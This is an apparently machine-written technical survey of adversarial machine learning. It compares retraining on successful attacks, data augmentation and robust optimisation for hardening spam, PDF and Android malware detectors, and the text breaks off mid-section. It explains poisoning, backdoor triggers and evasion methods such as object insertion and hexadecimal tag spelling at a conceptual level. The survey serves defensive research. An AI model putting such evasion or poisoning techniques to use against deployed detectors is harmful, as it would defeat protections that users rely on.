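# Training against manipulated data: retraining, data augmentation and robust optimisation compared

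## Where data can be manipulated and what the defender can do

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. An attacker who can alter those examples, or the inputs the model receives once it is in service, can make it fail in ways that suit the attacker. Adversarial machine learning studies such attacks and the defences against them, and it is older than the current generation of neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first messages altered to evade simple spam filters to 2004 and the first known attack through training data to 2006. The 2006 attack targeted software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

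Some defences clean the data or screen the inputs. Others change how the model trains. These include retraining on attacks that succeed against the model, augmenting the data with altered copies, and optimising for the worst change an attacker could make. All three train on altered data, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in who chooses the alterations and when. How much that difference matters depends on the stage at which the attacker can manipulate the data.

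### A spam filter and its loss

A spam filter is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns a label. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) represents each email as a list of numbers x (for example, whether a given word occurs) with a label y, which is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. Training adjusts the parameters θ of the filter f, which in a very simple filter are one weight per word.

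A loss function ℓ scores each answer against the true label, with a higher score for a worse answer. The crudest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training usually relies on a smoother substitute, because a bare count of errors gives no hint of which way to move the weights. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

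$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

In practice, training often adds a penalty on large weights. Every example counts for 1/n in the average loss, whoever supplied it, so an email that a spammer planted counts as much as an honest one. The average covers only the emails in the sample, so a filter can achieve a low loss and still let through a lightly reworded copy of spam from that sample.

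### From the clean source to deployment

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, set out the path of the data as a chain, following the scheme of Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*:

$$P_0 \ \xrightarrow{\text{contamination}}\ P_{\text{train}} \ \xrightarrow{\text{sampling}}\ \hat{P}_n \ \xrightarrow{\text{shift}}\ P_{\text{test}}$$

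For the filter, P₀ is the clean source, which is the mail people really receive, with labels no one has tampered with. P_train is the stream that reaches the company's collection, including anything an attacker has added. The sample P̂ₙ is the n emails the company collects from that stream. The company then trains the filter, and P_test is the mail the finished filter has to classify.

An adversary can act at the first arrow and at the last. The middle arrow involves only chance, since a small sample can misrepresent its source without any attacker. At the first arrow, the attacker corrupts the training data before the defender acts, so the defender holds the damaged data and could in principle find and repair the damage. At the last arrow, the attacker moves second and can probe the finished model, so the defender has to prepare for changes the attacker has not made yet. Blanchet and colleagues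 base their whole comparison on this order of moves, which also explains why preparing for the worst case can backfire when the training data is already poisoned.

**Test-time manipulation**, or evasion, is the attack at the last arrow. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input so that the model handles it wrongly. In the research literature, the attacker typically computes which direction of change in each pixel of an image raises the model's loss, then shifts every pixel that way by an amount too small for a person to notice. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier in a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

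**Training-time manipulation**, or poisoning, happens at the first arrow. Attackers can use ordinary data sources such as open datasets, scraped web pages and data from outside vendors (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*). Poisoning attacks can be grouped by the attacker's goal.

- *Damage to overall accuracy* (availability poisoning). In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the researchers fed the filter spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter came to associate ordinary vocabulary with spam and blocked so much good mail that it was no longer worth running. An attack like this shows up in routine accuracy figures, though perhaps only after the company has paid for the training.
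- *A chosen error on a chosen input* (targeted poisoning). The attacker wants one message, or a handful, to get the wrong label, and leaves the rest of the filter's behaviour alone. Overall accuracy barely moves, so routine monitoring is little help.
- *A hidden trigger* (backdoor poisoning). In BadNets, the 2017 attack that introduced the idea, the researchers put a small patch on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained model worked normally on clean images and assigned the chosen class to any image with the patch. For a spam filter the trigger could be a rare phrase.

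A backdoor attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later put it into a live input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature needs control of both training data and live inputs.

It also matters whether the attacker controls the labels. Flipping labels is easy, and Zhao and colleagues cite work in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate greatly reduced a filter's detection rate. In malware detection, anyone can upload a file to the shared platforms from which security companies draw their samples, but the attacker often cannot choose its label because antivirus engines assign it. Poisoning without control of the labels is called clean-label poisoning, and a clean-label backdoor typically needs more poisoned examples to work.

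### What the attacker is allowed to do

No defence holds against an attacker who can do anything. Such an attacker could overwrite the model's parameters, or replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog and count the answer "dog" as an error. A claim of robustness therefore needs a **threat model**, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. One reason the paper gives for stating the threat model is that, without it, either no experiment could refute a defence's claim or a trivial experiment would.

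The **attack budget** is the part of the threat model that quantifies the attacker's capabilities. For images, it is usually a limit on the distance between the original and the altered picture. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. This gives 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to between 0 and 1.

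An L-infinity limit caps the largest change to any single value. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker can change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. An L2 limit caps the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its usual value is 0.5, which allows the attacker to move one colour value by half the range or all of them by little more than two steps each. Changing every value by the full 8/255 would give an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. The L2 limit is therefore tighter in practice, although it allows some changes that the L-infinity limit doesn't, such as moving one value by half the range.

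These limits are more convenient than realistic. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against richer ones. However, resisting tiny changes does not show that a model will resist richer ones. For malware, distance from the original file hardly matters, because the attacker can rewrite as much of the file as necessary as long as the program still does its harm. A spammer has a similar constraint, since the message must still sell something.

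A poisoning budget normally limits the number or share of training examples an adversary can corrupt. Li and colleagues (2025) use a stronger adversary from robust statistics, who sees the whole clean sample and then replaces a fixed share of it, below one half, with anything. With 10,000 emails and a budget of 1%, this adversary can pick the 100 honest emails it most wants to remove and replace them with 100 emails with arbitrary text and labels. Most real spammers can only add emails, so a defence that works against the stronger adversary should also work against them.

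Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters and usually its training data, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameter values. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the number of queries, the available computation and the time as further parts of a black-box attacker's budget. A cap on queries has to be tight to do much good, because recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

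Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, following the principle from cryptography that only a small, replaceable key should be secret. A defence that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to a black-box attacker with the same budget, but the reverse does not hold. Testing under this assumption requires designing an attack against the particular defence rather than using an existing one.

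### Scoring a filter under attack

Suppose a test set holds ten emails, five spam and five legitimate. When nobody interferes, the filter labels nine correctly and misses one spam message, so its **clean accuracy** is 90%.

Now a spammer rewrites the four spam messages that the filter caught, within some agreed budget, and three of the rewritten versions get through. The filter still classifies the five legitimate emails and one spam message correctly, six out of ten, so its **robust accuracy** against this attack is 60%. The **attack success rate** is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, here three out of four, or 75%. Someone could also reasonably count the message that the filter missed from the start as a fifth attempt, which makes the rate four out of five, or 80%. Two papers can therefore report different success rates for identical results, and Carlini and colleagues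 note that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original input correctly before an altered version counts as an attack.

A backdoor needs its own score because attack success rate and clean accuracy can't be worked out from each other. If the same filter had a hidden trigger, it might still label nine of the ten ordinary emails correctly (a clean accuracy of 90%) yet pass all five spam messages once the spammer added the trigger phrase (an attack success rate of 100%).

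Robust accuracy also depends on how good the attack is. A weak attack misses changes that a better one would find, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. *RobustBench* (2020), the standard public leaderboard for image models, reduces the problem by running the same ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks, AutoAttack, on every entry. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the results for the robust models on that leaderboard:

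| Test set and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Even models built for robustness lose an average of 15 to 35 percentage points of accuracy under attack. In the table, the L2 models on CIFAR-10 score 23 points higher under attack than the L-infinity models, but their attacker was allowed smaller changes to the images, so the gap is not evidence of better training. Comparing attacks with different goals calls for even more caution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing the success rate of a targeted backdoor with the loss of performance that an adversarial patch causes, since the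 two measure different risks.

### Three ways to train on altered data

In **iterative retraining**, an attack algorithm searches after each full round of training for altered data that evades the newly trained model. The defender adds the successful attacks to the training set with their correct labels, trains again and repeats the cycle. RAD, the algorithm in the 2016 paper by Li and colleagues, works this way.

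In **data augmentation**, the defender chooses how to alter the training data by a rule that doesn't depend on the current model's errors. The alterations can be random misspellings, noisy or cropped images, or saved attacks from an earlier model. The defender can make these choices before or during training, so adding fresh random noise at every step still counts as augmentation.

In **robust optimisation**, the defender chooses the model with the lowest loss under the worst change that the threat model allows against that model. Finding the exact worst change for a neural network is usually infeasible, so in practice an attack algorithm computes a new approximation against the current model at every training step.

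Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a broader form of robust optimisation in which the adversary may shift the whole data distribution within a set distance of a reference distribution. The adversary can then make some kinds of email more common as well as alter individual messages.

The literature uses "adversarial training" for several of these methods. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the term for training on the worst-case objective, which they do by replacing each training input with an attack on the current model. Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial training as augmenting the data with attacks generated iteratively during training, which would fit RAD about as well. Mądry and colleagues also mention the common practice of adding attacks from a fast one-step method to the dataset. This is data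 augmentation if the defender computes the attacks once and stores them, and a rough kind of robust optimisation if they recompute the attacks as the model changes.

From here on, **adversarial training** means only approximate robust optimisation, with attacks recomputed against the current model at every training step. In published papers, the term may refer to any of the three methods. The quickest way to tell which one a paper uses is to check how often its algorithm computes the attack.

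## Retraining on the attacks that beat the model

Iterative retraining is the easiest of the three methods to add to an existing system because it doesn't change the learning algorithm. The defender needs a way to train a classifier and a way to attack it, and alternates between the two. Others had retrained models on successful attacks before 2016, though not as the main point of their work. Li and colleagues turned the practice into a definite algorithm, RAD, and proved a guarantee about the classifier it returns.

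### The RAD loop

RAD needs a labelled training set and an attack routine. The routine takes the current parameters θ and a malicious example xᵢ, and returns an altered version of the example, O(θ, xᵢ). If no alteration is worth the effort to the attacker, it returns xᵢ unchanged. RAD keeps a list Nᵢ of altered versions for each malicious example. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with every list empty.
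2. Train the classifier on the original data plus everything in the lists, with each listed attack labelled as malicious.
3. Run the attack routine against this classifier, once for each malicious example.
4. Add each result that is not yet in the data to the list of the example it came from.
5. If step 4 added nothing, stop and return the classifier. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The routine creates attacks only from malicious examples, since people who send legitimate mail have no reason to disguise it. It never removes examples from the training data, so each new classifier also trains on the attacks that beat earlier ones. Otherwise, the loop could fix one weakness, bring back an older one and repeat this forever.

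If the number of possible inputs is finite, the loop must end, because it will eventually have nothing left to add. That guarantee is not very useful on its own, because a filter that records whether each of 2,000 words is present has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. In practice, Li and colleagues found that RAD stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

### Why the final training loss is an upper bound

Standard training measures the loss on spam as the company collected it. A spammer who reacts to the filter will send something else, so the defender should care about the loss on the altered version. Li and colleagues call this the adversarial risk:

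$$\mathcal{L}_A(\theta)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{O}(\theta,x_i)),+1\big)+\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$$

The first sum is the loss on legitimate mail, the second is the loss on spam after the spammer has reacted, and the last term is the usual penalty on large weights. The second sum is hard to minimise because θ appears in both the filter and the spammer's reaction, so when the defender adjusts a weight, the spammer's best message may change too.

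RAD avoids this difficulty by training on fixed lists. In its last round, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_N(\theta)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),-1\big)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\ \sum_{z\,\in\,N_i\cup\{x_i\}}\ell\big(f_\theta(z),+1\big)+\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$$

which any ordinary learning algorithm can handle. The two quantities are related by a short argument. Call the returned parameters θ̂. RAD stopped because the attacks on θ̂ produced nothing new, so for every spam message the attack O(θ̂, xᵢ) was already in the data. The inner sum therefore contains the loss on that attack, along with losses on the original message and on older attacks. Strike out everything in the inner sum except the loss on the current attack. Losses are never negative, so the total can't rise, and what remains is exactly the adversarial risk of θ̂. That risk in turn can't be lower than the best that any parameters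 achieve:

$$\mathcal{L}_N(\hat\theta)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_A(\hat\theta)\ \ge\ \min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_A(\theta)$$

The published proposition compares the two ends of this chain. The first inequality is more useful to a company about to deploy the filter, because it bounds the adversarial loss of the filter the company actually has. Both inequalities apply only to the training messages, so neither gives a guarantee for new mail.

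The argument requires a non-negative loss, since striking out negative terms might raise the total. The published version also requires the last training step to minimise the training loss exactly. In that version, the training loss of *any* parameters, not just the returned ones, is at least the best achievable adversarial risk, which follows only if no parameters have a lower training loss than θ̂. Training can get arbitrarily close to the minimum for logistic regression or a linear filter, but usually not for a neural network. The chain above still holds when training is inexact, because it concerns only the returned model.

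The attack routine must also be as good as the real attacker, which is the most doubtful condition. For many models of the attacker, finding the best evasion is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. If the defender uses an approximate routine, the bound covers only the damage from that routine, and a cleverer spammer can do more. Ties are also a problem, because when two rewrites suit the spammer equally well, RAD may store one while the spammer sends the other.

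### How loose the bound can be

An upper bound can be far above the quantity it limits. Suppose the data includes one spam message, RAD has stored three rewrites of it, and the spammer has no other rewrites. The loss counts errors, with no penalty on weights. Filter A catches the original and all three rewrites but blocks two legitimate emails. Filter B catches the original and blocks no legitimate emails but misses all three rewrites.

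| | Final training loss | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2 | 2 |
| Filter B | 3 | 1 |

The spammer has one message to send and will use one rewrite of it, so filter B makes only one error. RAD counts three errors for filter B, so it picks filter A, which makes two.

An obvious fix is to give each of the four copies of the message a quarter of the weight. Filter B's training loss then falls to 0.75, and the defender picks B, which is the better filter. But 0.75 is below B's true adversarial risk of 1, so the training loss is no longer an upper bound on that risk. Li and colleagues warn in a footnote that removing or reweighting the added attacks to restore the balance of spam and legitimate mail removes this guarantee.

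The bound is tight when the classifier has almost no loss on every stored attack, because the surplus terms are then close to zero. It becomes loose when malicious and legitimate examples overlap and the lists grow long.

Li and colleagues also worked out what an imperfect attack routine costs. Their routine, coordinate greedy, picks a feature at random, changes it in whatever way helps the attacker most, and repeats until the improvement stalls. What helps the attacker is a lower value of the filter's maliciousness score plus the cost of the changes. The search can get stuck, so it restarts from several random points and keeps the best result. Let p_L be the probability that it still misses the best attack after L restarts, and B the number of malicious examples. For a loss that counts errors, the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − p once the defender adds

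$$\delta = B\,p_L+\frac{\sqrt{(\ln p)^2-8B\,p_L\ln p}\;-\;\ln p}{2}$$

With 1,000 spam messages, a miss rate of 1% and p = 0.05, δ is about 19, so the defender must allow for about 19 more evasions than the training loss shows. In the experiments, the miss rate fell quickly towards zero as the restarts increased. The search therefore seems reliable, but a real spammer may have different costs, or ways of changing a message that the model of the attacker leaves out.

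### RAD against an exact solver

Li and colleagues tested how much the looseness matters by comparing RAD with SMA, an earlier algorithm that minimises the adversarial risk directly, as a large optimisation problem with whole-number variables. They used the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt company's mail, with 30 features, each recording whether a particular word is present. They scored each filter by F1, which combines the share of flagged mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter flags.

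RAD performed nearly as well as SMA, especially when changes carried a non-trivial penalty for the spammer, so the looseness evidently did little harm on this problem. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible, performed much worse without retraining. RAD also ran far faster than SMA.

However, SMA can handle only about 10 to 30 features, so the comparison was at the limit of what it could solve. Li and colleagues could not make the same comparison in their larger experiments, which used 2,000 word frequencies. In those experiments, the accuracy of the retrained filters under attack hardly depended on how easily the spammer could make changes. This shows that RAD resists the attack it trained on even with many features, but not that it is close to the optimum. The researchers also tested retrained classifiers without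 an attack, on a different dataset of images of handwritten digits. These classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones, and sometimes slightly better.

Another test used human attackers. In an earlier experiment, volunteers had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past an SVM filter. Li and colleagues trained RAD on a statistical model of the volunteers' behaviour and tested it on emails the volunteers had submitted. The retrained filter caught more of them. The volunteers were much weaker attackers than the optimisation routine. Ten emails are a small sample, but unlike most of the other experiments, this one used different attacks for training and evaluation.

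### Editing files and editing features

In RAD's main experiments, the attack routine altered lists of numbers rather than emails. The difference is small for word counts, since a spammer can usually add or drop a word, but much larger for malware.

In a malware detector, a feature extractor turns the file into a list of numbers and a classifier labels the list. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) treats the two separately because malware experts write the extractor, whereas the classifier is typically a general-purpose algorithm that doesn't take the structure of programs into account. An attacker has to change the file itself, so a *realistic attack* (also called "problem-space" or "realizable") edits the file, checks that the malware still works and lets the extractor produce new features. A *feature-space attack* changes the features directly.

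Feature-space attacks are fast and suit mathematical optimisation, but their output may not correspond to any working program. Most also limit or penalise the size of the change, though size hardly matters for malware. Malware still works after a thousand idle instructions are added, but removing a single JavaScript tag can disable it. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, padding a file alone can change almost any feature that a detector reads without running the program.

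RAD can use either kind of attack, so the defender has to choose. Realistic attacks are slow and need expert knowledge of the file format, so it would be convenient if the faster, easier kind were enough.

### The PDF malware experiments

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. A PDF is a tree of objects, and two of the detectors, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, record which paths through the tree are present. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to JavaScript that runs when someone opens the file. SL2013 uses 6,087 of these paths as features, and Hidost uses 961. A third detector, PDFRate, uses 135 features of the file's content and metadata. The researchers built one version of PDFRate with real-valued features and another with yes-or-no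 features, which gave them four classifiers, all SVMs.

The realistic attack was EvadeML, which deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It uses artificial evolution, keeping a population of 48 variants and mutating the promising ones for up to 20 generations. To evaluate the variants, it scores them with the detector and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated machine that shows whether the file still does harm. To save time, Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on only 40 malicious files in each retraining round. They then ran it against each finished detector on 100 other malicious files and reported the share for which EvadeML failed.

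The feature-space attack used a coordinate greedy search and penalised squared distance from the original features. Retraining used the same loop for both attacks, so the comparison isolates the choice of attack fairly well. The last row of the table is for a modified feature-space attack that does not change certain features.

| Retraining attack | SL2013 | Hidost | PDFRate, real-valued | PDFRate, yes-or-no |
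|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| EvadeML | 96% | 98% | 96% | not needed |
| Feature-space attack | 62% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Feature-space attack with conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% | not applicable | 100% |

With 100 test files, a figure of 62% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Sampling error could explain the gap between 96% and 98%, but not the gap between 62% and 96%.

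For the two detectors that read file structure, retraining on the feature-space attack gave much less protection than retraining on the real attack. For PDFRate, it gave as much or more. Whether a feature-space attack is good enough therefore depends on the features, even when the files and the type of classifier are the same. PDFRate resisted EvadeML without retraining when its features were yes-or-no values, but had almost no defence when the same features were real-valued.

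Feature-space retraining also reduced performance on ordinary files more than retraining on EvadeML did. At the very low false-alarm rates that security products need, detectors trained on the feature-space attack caught noticeably less malware than those trained on EvadeML. For SL2013, Tong and colleagues tried penalising the simulated attacker less for making changes, which made the detector slightly more robust but its ordinary performance clearly worse.

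### Conserved features

The simulated attacker can delete the JavaScript that makes a PDF dangerous, and retraining then teaches the detector to classify the harmless result as malicious. Tong and colleagues barred the attacker from changing a few "conserved" features, meaning features that would break the malware if changed alone.

They found these features by deleting each object in turn from the malicious PDFs in the retraining set and running what was left in the sandbox. If the file still did harm, the attacker could do without the object, so its feature was not conserved. If the harm stopped, they put a harmless object from another PDF in the same place and ran the file again, and they kept the feature only if the file was still harmless. The results sometimes differed between files, so they dropped a feature if it was dispensable at least three times as often as it was essential.

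This left 8 features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. The modified attack is the same as before, with one constraint:

$$\min_{x}\ f(x)+\lambda\,c(x_M,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_j=x_{M,j}\ \text{ for every conserved feature } j$$

Here x_M is the original malicious file's list of features, f is the detector's score and c is the penalty for the changes, weighted by λ. Holding 8 of 6,087 features fixed raised SL2013's robustness from 62% to 87%, and holding 7 of 961 fixed raised Hidost's from 70% to 100%. This also recovered much of the performance lost on ordinary files.

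Ordinary statistics would not have picked out the conserved features. When the researchers limited an SVM to 8 of SL2013's features, only 3 of those it selected were conserved, and it included all 8 conserved features only when allowed 510. A feature can be a good sign of malware merely because malware authors are careless (many leave out the author's name, for instance), and an attacker can freely change such a feature. An expert's guess was not reliable either. Fixing only the features that involve JavaScript gave 100% on SL2013 but 53% on Hidost.

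The improved feature-space attack still depends on real files and on the same sandbox that EvadeML uses to check whether a variant works. The experiments show that a little domain knowledge helps a lot, but they don't show that it can be left out. The published method also handles only yes-or-no features, so the real-valued version of PDFRate has no entry in that row.

### When the attacker switches methods

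Retraining on EvadeML reached at least 96% wherever it was needed, but EvadeML was also the attack used in the test. When Tong and colleagues then tested with held-out attacks, which had played no part in the retraining, the ranking reversed.

MalGAN is an attack in which a neural network learns which features to add to a malicious file. Against it, the detectors hardened on EvadeML had a robustness of 0% in most cases, while those trained with conserved features fixed stayed at 100% in all cases. Two details weaken this contrast slightly. The researchers did not build actual PDFs for MalGAN but assumed that an attacker could, since it only adds features. Also, one of the three "EvadeML-hardened" detectors, the yes-or-no version of PDFRate, had not been retrained on EvadeML's attacks because it had never needed it.

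Other held-out attacks gave similar results. Mimicry+, which makes a malicious PDF resemble the files that the detector rates most harmless, largely defeated the EvadeML-hardened, real-valued PDFRate, but the feature-space version withstood it. Reverse Mimicry, which hides a malicious payload in a harmless file, defeated the EvadeML-hardened detectors in most cases. A custom attack exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extractor by spelling tag names in hexadecimal code, which hid the conserved features. A detector that used only conserved features fell to 0%, and the EvadeML-hardened, real-valued PDFRate fell to 30%. The yes-or-no detector that had trained on all its features with the conserved ones fixed scored 98%.

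MalGAN's success against the defence retrained with EvadeML is more surprising than its failure against the feature-space defence. EvadeML can also insert objects, so it can make every kind of change that MalGAN makes. But its evolutionary search starts from 40 files and reuses mutations that worked before, so it visits only a small part of what it could reach. Coordinate greedy starts from random points and can change any feature, so it probably explores a wider range of examples, many of them unrealistic. Tong and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits RAD's guarantee, which covers only the attack routine used in retraining.

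### When a simplified attack is enough

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) followed the PDF study's design closely on Android, with 40 retraining files and 100 test files, but found that retraining on feature-space attacks worked less well. One of its detectors, MaMaDroid, models how an app's code moves between software packages. Before retraining, two realistic attacks that shift code from one part of the app to another always evaded it. Retraining on the realistic attacks raised its robustness to 77% and 96%. Its robustness stayed at 0% after retraining on either of two feature-space attacks.

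Retraining on the wrong attack could make a detector worse. A neural network that used the features of Drebin, another well-known Android detector, caught 61% of apps with disguised permission requests. After retraining on the coordinate greedy attack, it caught 50%. However, Berger and colleagues often found that retraining on one realistic attack helped against another, which was unexpected given the PDF experiments. The benefit tended to be greatest when both attacks altered the same part of the app. The researchers did not try holding conserved features fixed, so their results count against retraining on plain feature-space attacks but do not test the improved version on Android.

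Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, investigated why simplified attacks sometimes work by comparing them with realistic ones in three fields. For text, the simplified attack swaps letters and the realistic one replaces words with synonyms. For network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers) and for Windows malware, the simplified attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the features in small steps towards higher loss. The table gives the robust accuracy against the realistic attack in each field.

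| Task | Undefended | Trained on simplified attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The text and botnet models were trained on new attacks throughout, while the malware detector had a single round of retraining on 1,500 malicious files. Because of this difference, results can be compared within a row but not between rows.

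The simplified attack is much faster than the realistic one. For malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example and the realistic attack took 45 seconds. But using more simplified examples did not make up for their lack of realism. When Dyrmishi and colleagues raised the number of simplified malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, robustness did not change. Four times as much training on misspelled text did not help either.

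The result depended on whether the two attacks changed examples in the same direction. The researchers measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. It was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic, about 0.9 for text and 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port, so a model that resisted one also resisted the other. The realistic malware attack also changed the originals far more than PGD did.

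The malware detector was a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which has no gradients for PGD to follow. The researchers had to compute the PGD examples on a substitute neural network, which may explain part of PGD's failure. It can't explain all of it, because an attack that needs no gradients did no better. Retraining on that attack left robustness at 75.8%, even though the attack followed all the known rules about which combinations of features are valid. Following these rules is evidently not enough if the attack makes only changes that real attackers don't make.

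### Realistic attacks differ too

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, conclude that a defender should train on the full range of changes an attacker can make in practice, and possibly on nothing else. They tested a component of a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox. An attack program learned by trial and error which feasible changes got malware past the component. After a few rounds of retraining, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. The attacker and defender used the same set of changes in this test, so the result measures protection against changes the defender already knew about.

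In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) hardened a Windows malware detector against PGD and, in separate experiments, against MalGuise, which rewrites a program's control flow without changing its function. Their best defences cut PGD's success rate from 100% to 3.2% and MalGuise's from 13% to about 5%, without a large loss of detection. Training against either attack did not protect against the other.

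The "nothing else" half is harder to reconcile with the PDF experiments, in which training on many unrealistic examples gave the broadest protection. Realism and variety may both matter, and EvadeML may have offered only realism. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this because it compares two realistic attacks. Both could insert the same harmless pieces of code into Android malware, and they differed only in how they chose the pieces. APG always picks the piece that lowers the detector's score most. The REPLICANT attack learns a strategy by trial and error, and produces many different evasions as it learns.

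The researchers hardened seven detectors with 15 rounds of retraining on each attack. They call this adversarial training, but the attack ran between full rounds of training, as in RAD. The mean attack success rates afterwards were:

| Retraining attack | Success of REPLICANT | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT gave better average protection than training on APG, even against APG itself, although two of the seven detectors did slightly better against APG when trained on APG. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the attacks, because a greedy attack keeps taking the same few routes and the detector learns to block only those. Both kinds of training also lowered the detectors' mean F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month after training, from 80.4 to 74.8 with REPLICANT and to 77.3 with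 APG.

### When the attacks run out

RAD stops when the attack routine finds nothing new, which may be a sign that the model is safe. *Phantomware* (2026) proves that no attack generator can guarantee a successful evasion for every pair of detector and malware sample, because a detector may already catch every working variant of that sample. In that case the sample yields no more successful attacks to train on, which is the outcome the defender wants.

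A round of attacks may find no new evasions because none exist or because the search missed them. In the Android experiments, the number of new attacks fell sharply after five rounds when each round had the same computing budget. When McFadden and colleagues instead doubled the attack's training every five rounds, it kept finding new evasions through all 15 rounds. A defender who had kept the budget fixed could easily have concluded that the detector was robust when the attack was only undertrained. Finding no evasions is therefore stronger evidence of robustness when more effort goes into the search, and that effort has to grow as the detector improves.

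Even a thorough search covers only the changes that the defender thought of. McFadden and colleagues repeated the retraining with half of the code pieces, then gave the attacker the other half as well. REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3% against the detectors hardened on REPLICANT itself, and from 49.5% to 96.1% against those hardened on APG. Nothing else about the attack changed, so the new pieces alone undid almost all of the protection.

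Routine maintenance can also make detectors less robust. Malware and ordinary apps both change over time, so companies update their detectors with newly labelled examples. Monthly updates restored much of the hardened detectors' accuracy on new apps, but REPLICANT's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When the researchers added one round of attacks to each update, the rate stayed at 0.6%. These low figures come from attack strategies that were trained on the original detectors and then stayed fixed. An attacker who kept learning would probably do better, since REPLICANT reached 9.9% against hardened detectors when it could train on them directly.

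## Data augmentation with random changes and stored attacks

Iterative retraining needs a new search for attacks after every round, and a realistic search can be slow. Data augmentation avoids the repeated searches because its changes don't depend on the current model. It works fairly well when the attacker has few ways to change an input. When the attacker has many, random changes rarely include the ones an attacker would pick, and stored attacks can become outdated as the model changes during training.

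### The average change and the worst change

Augmentation with random changes minimises the average loss over a fixed distribution r of changes δ:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, contrast this with the worst-case objective, which takes the maximum over the set Δ of allowed changes instead:

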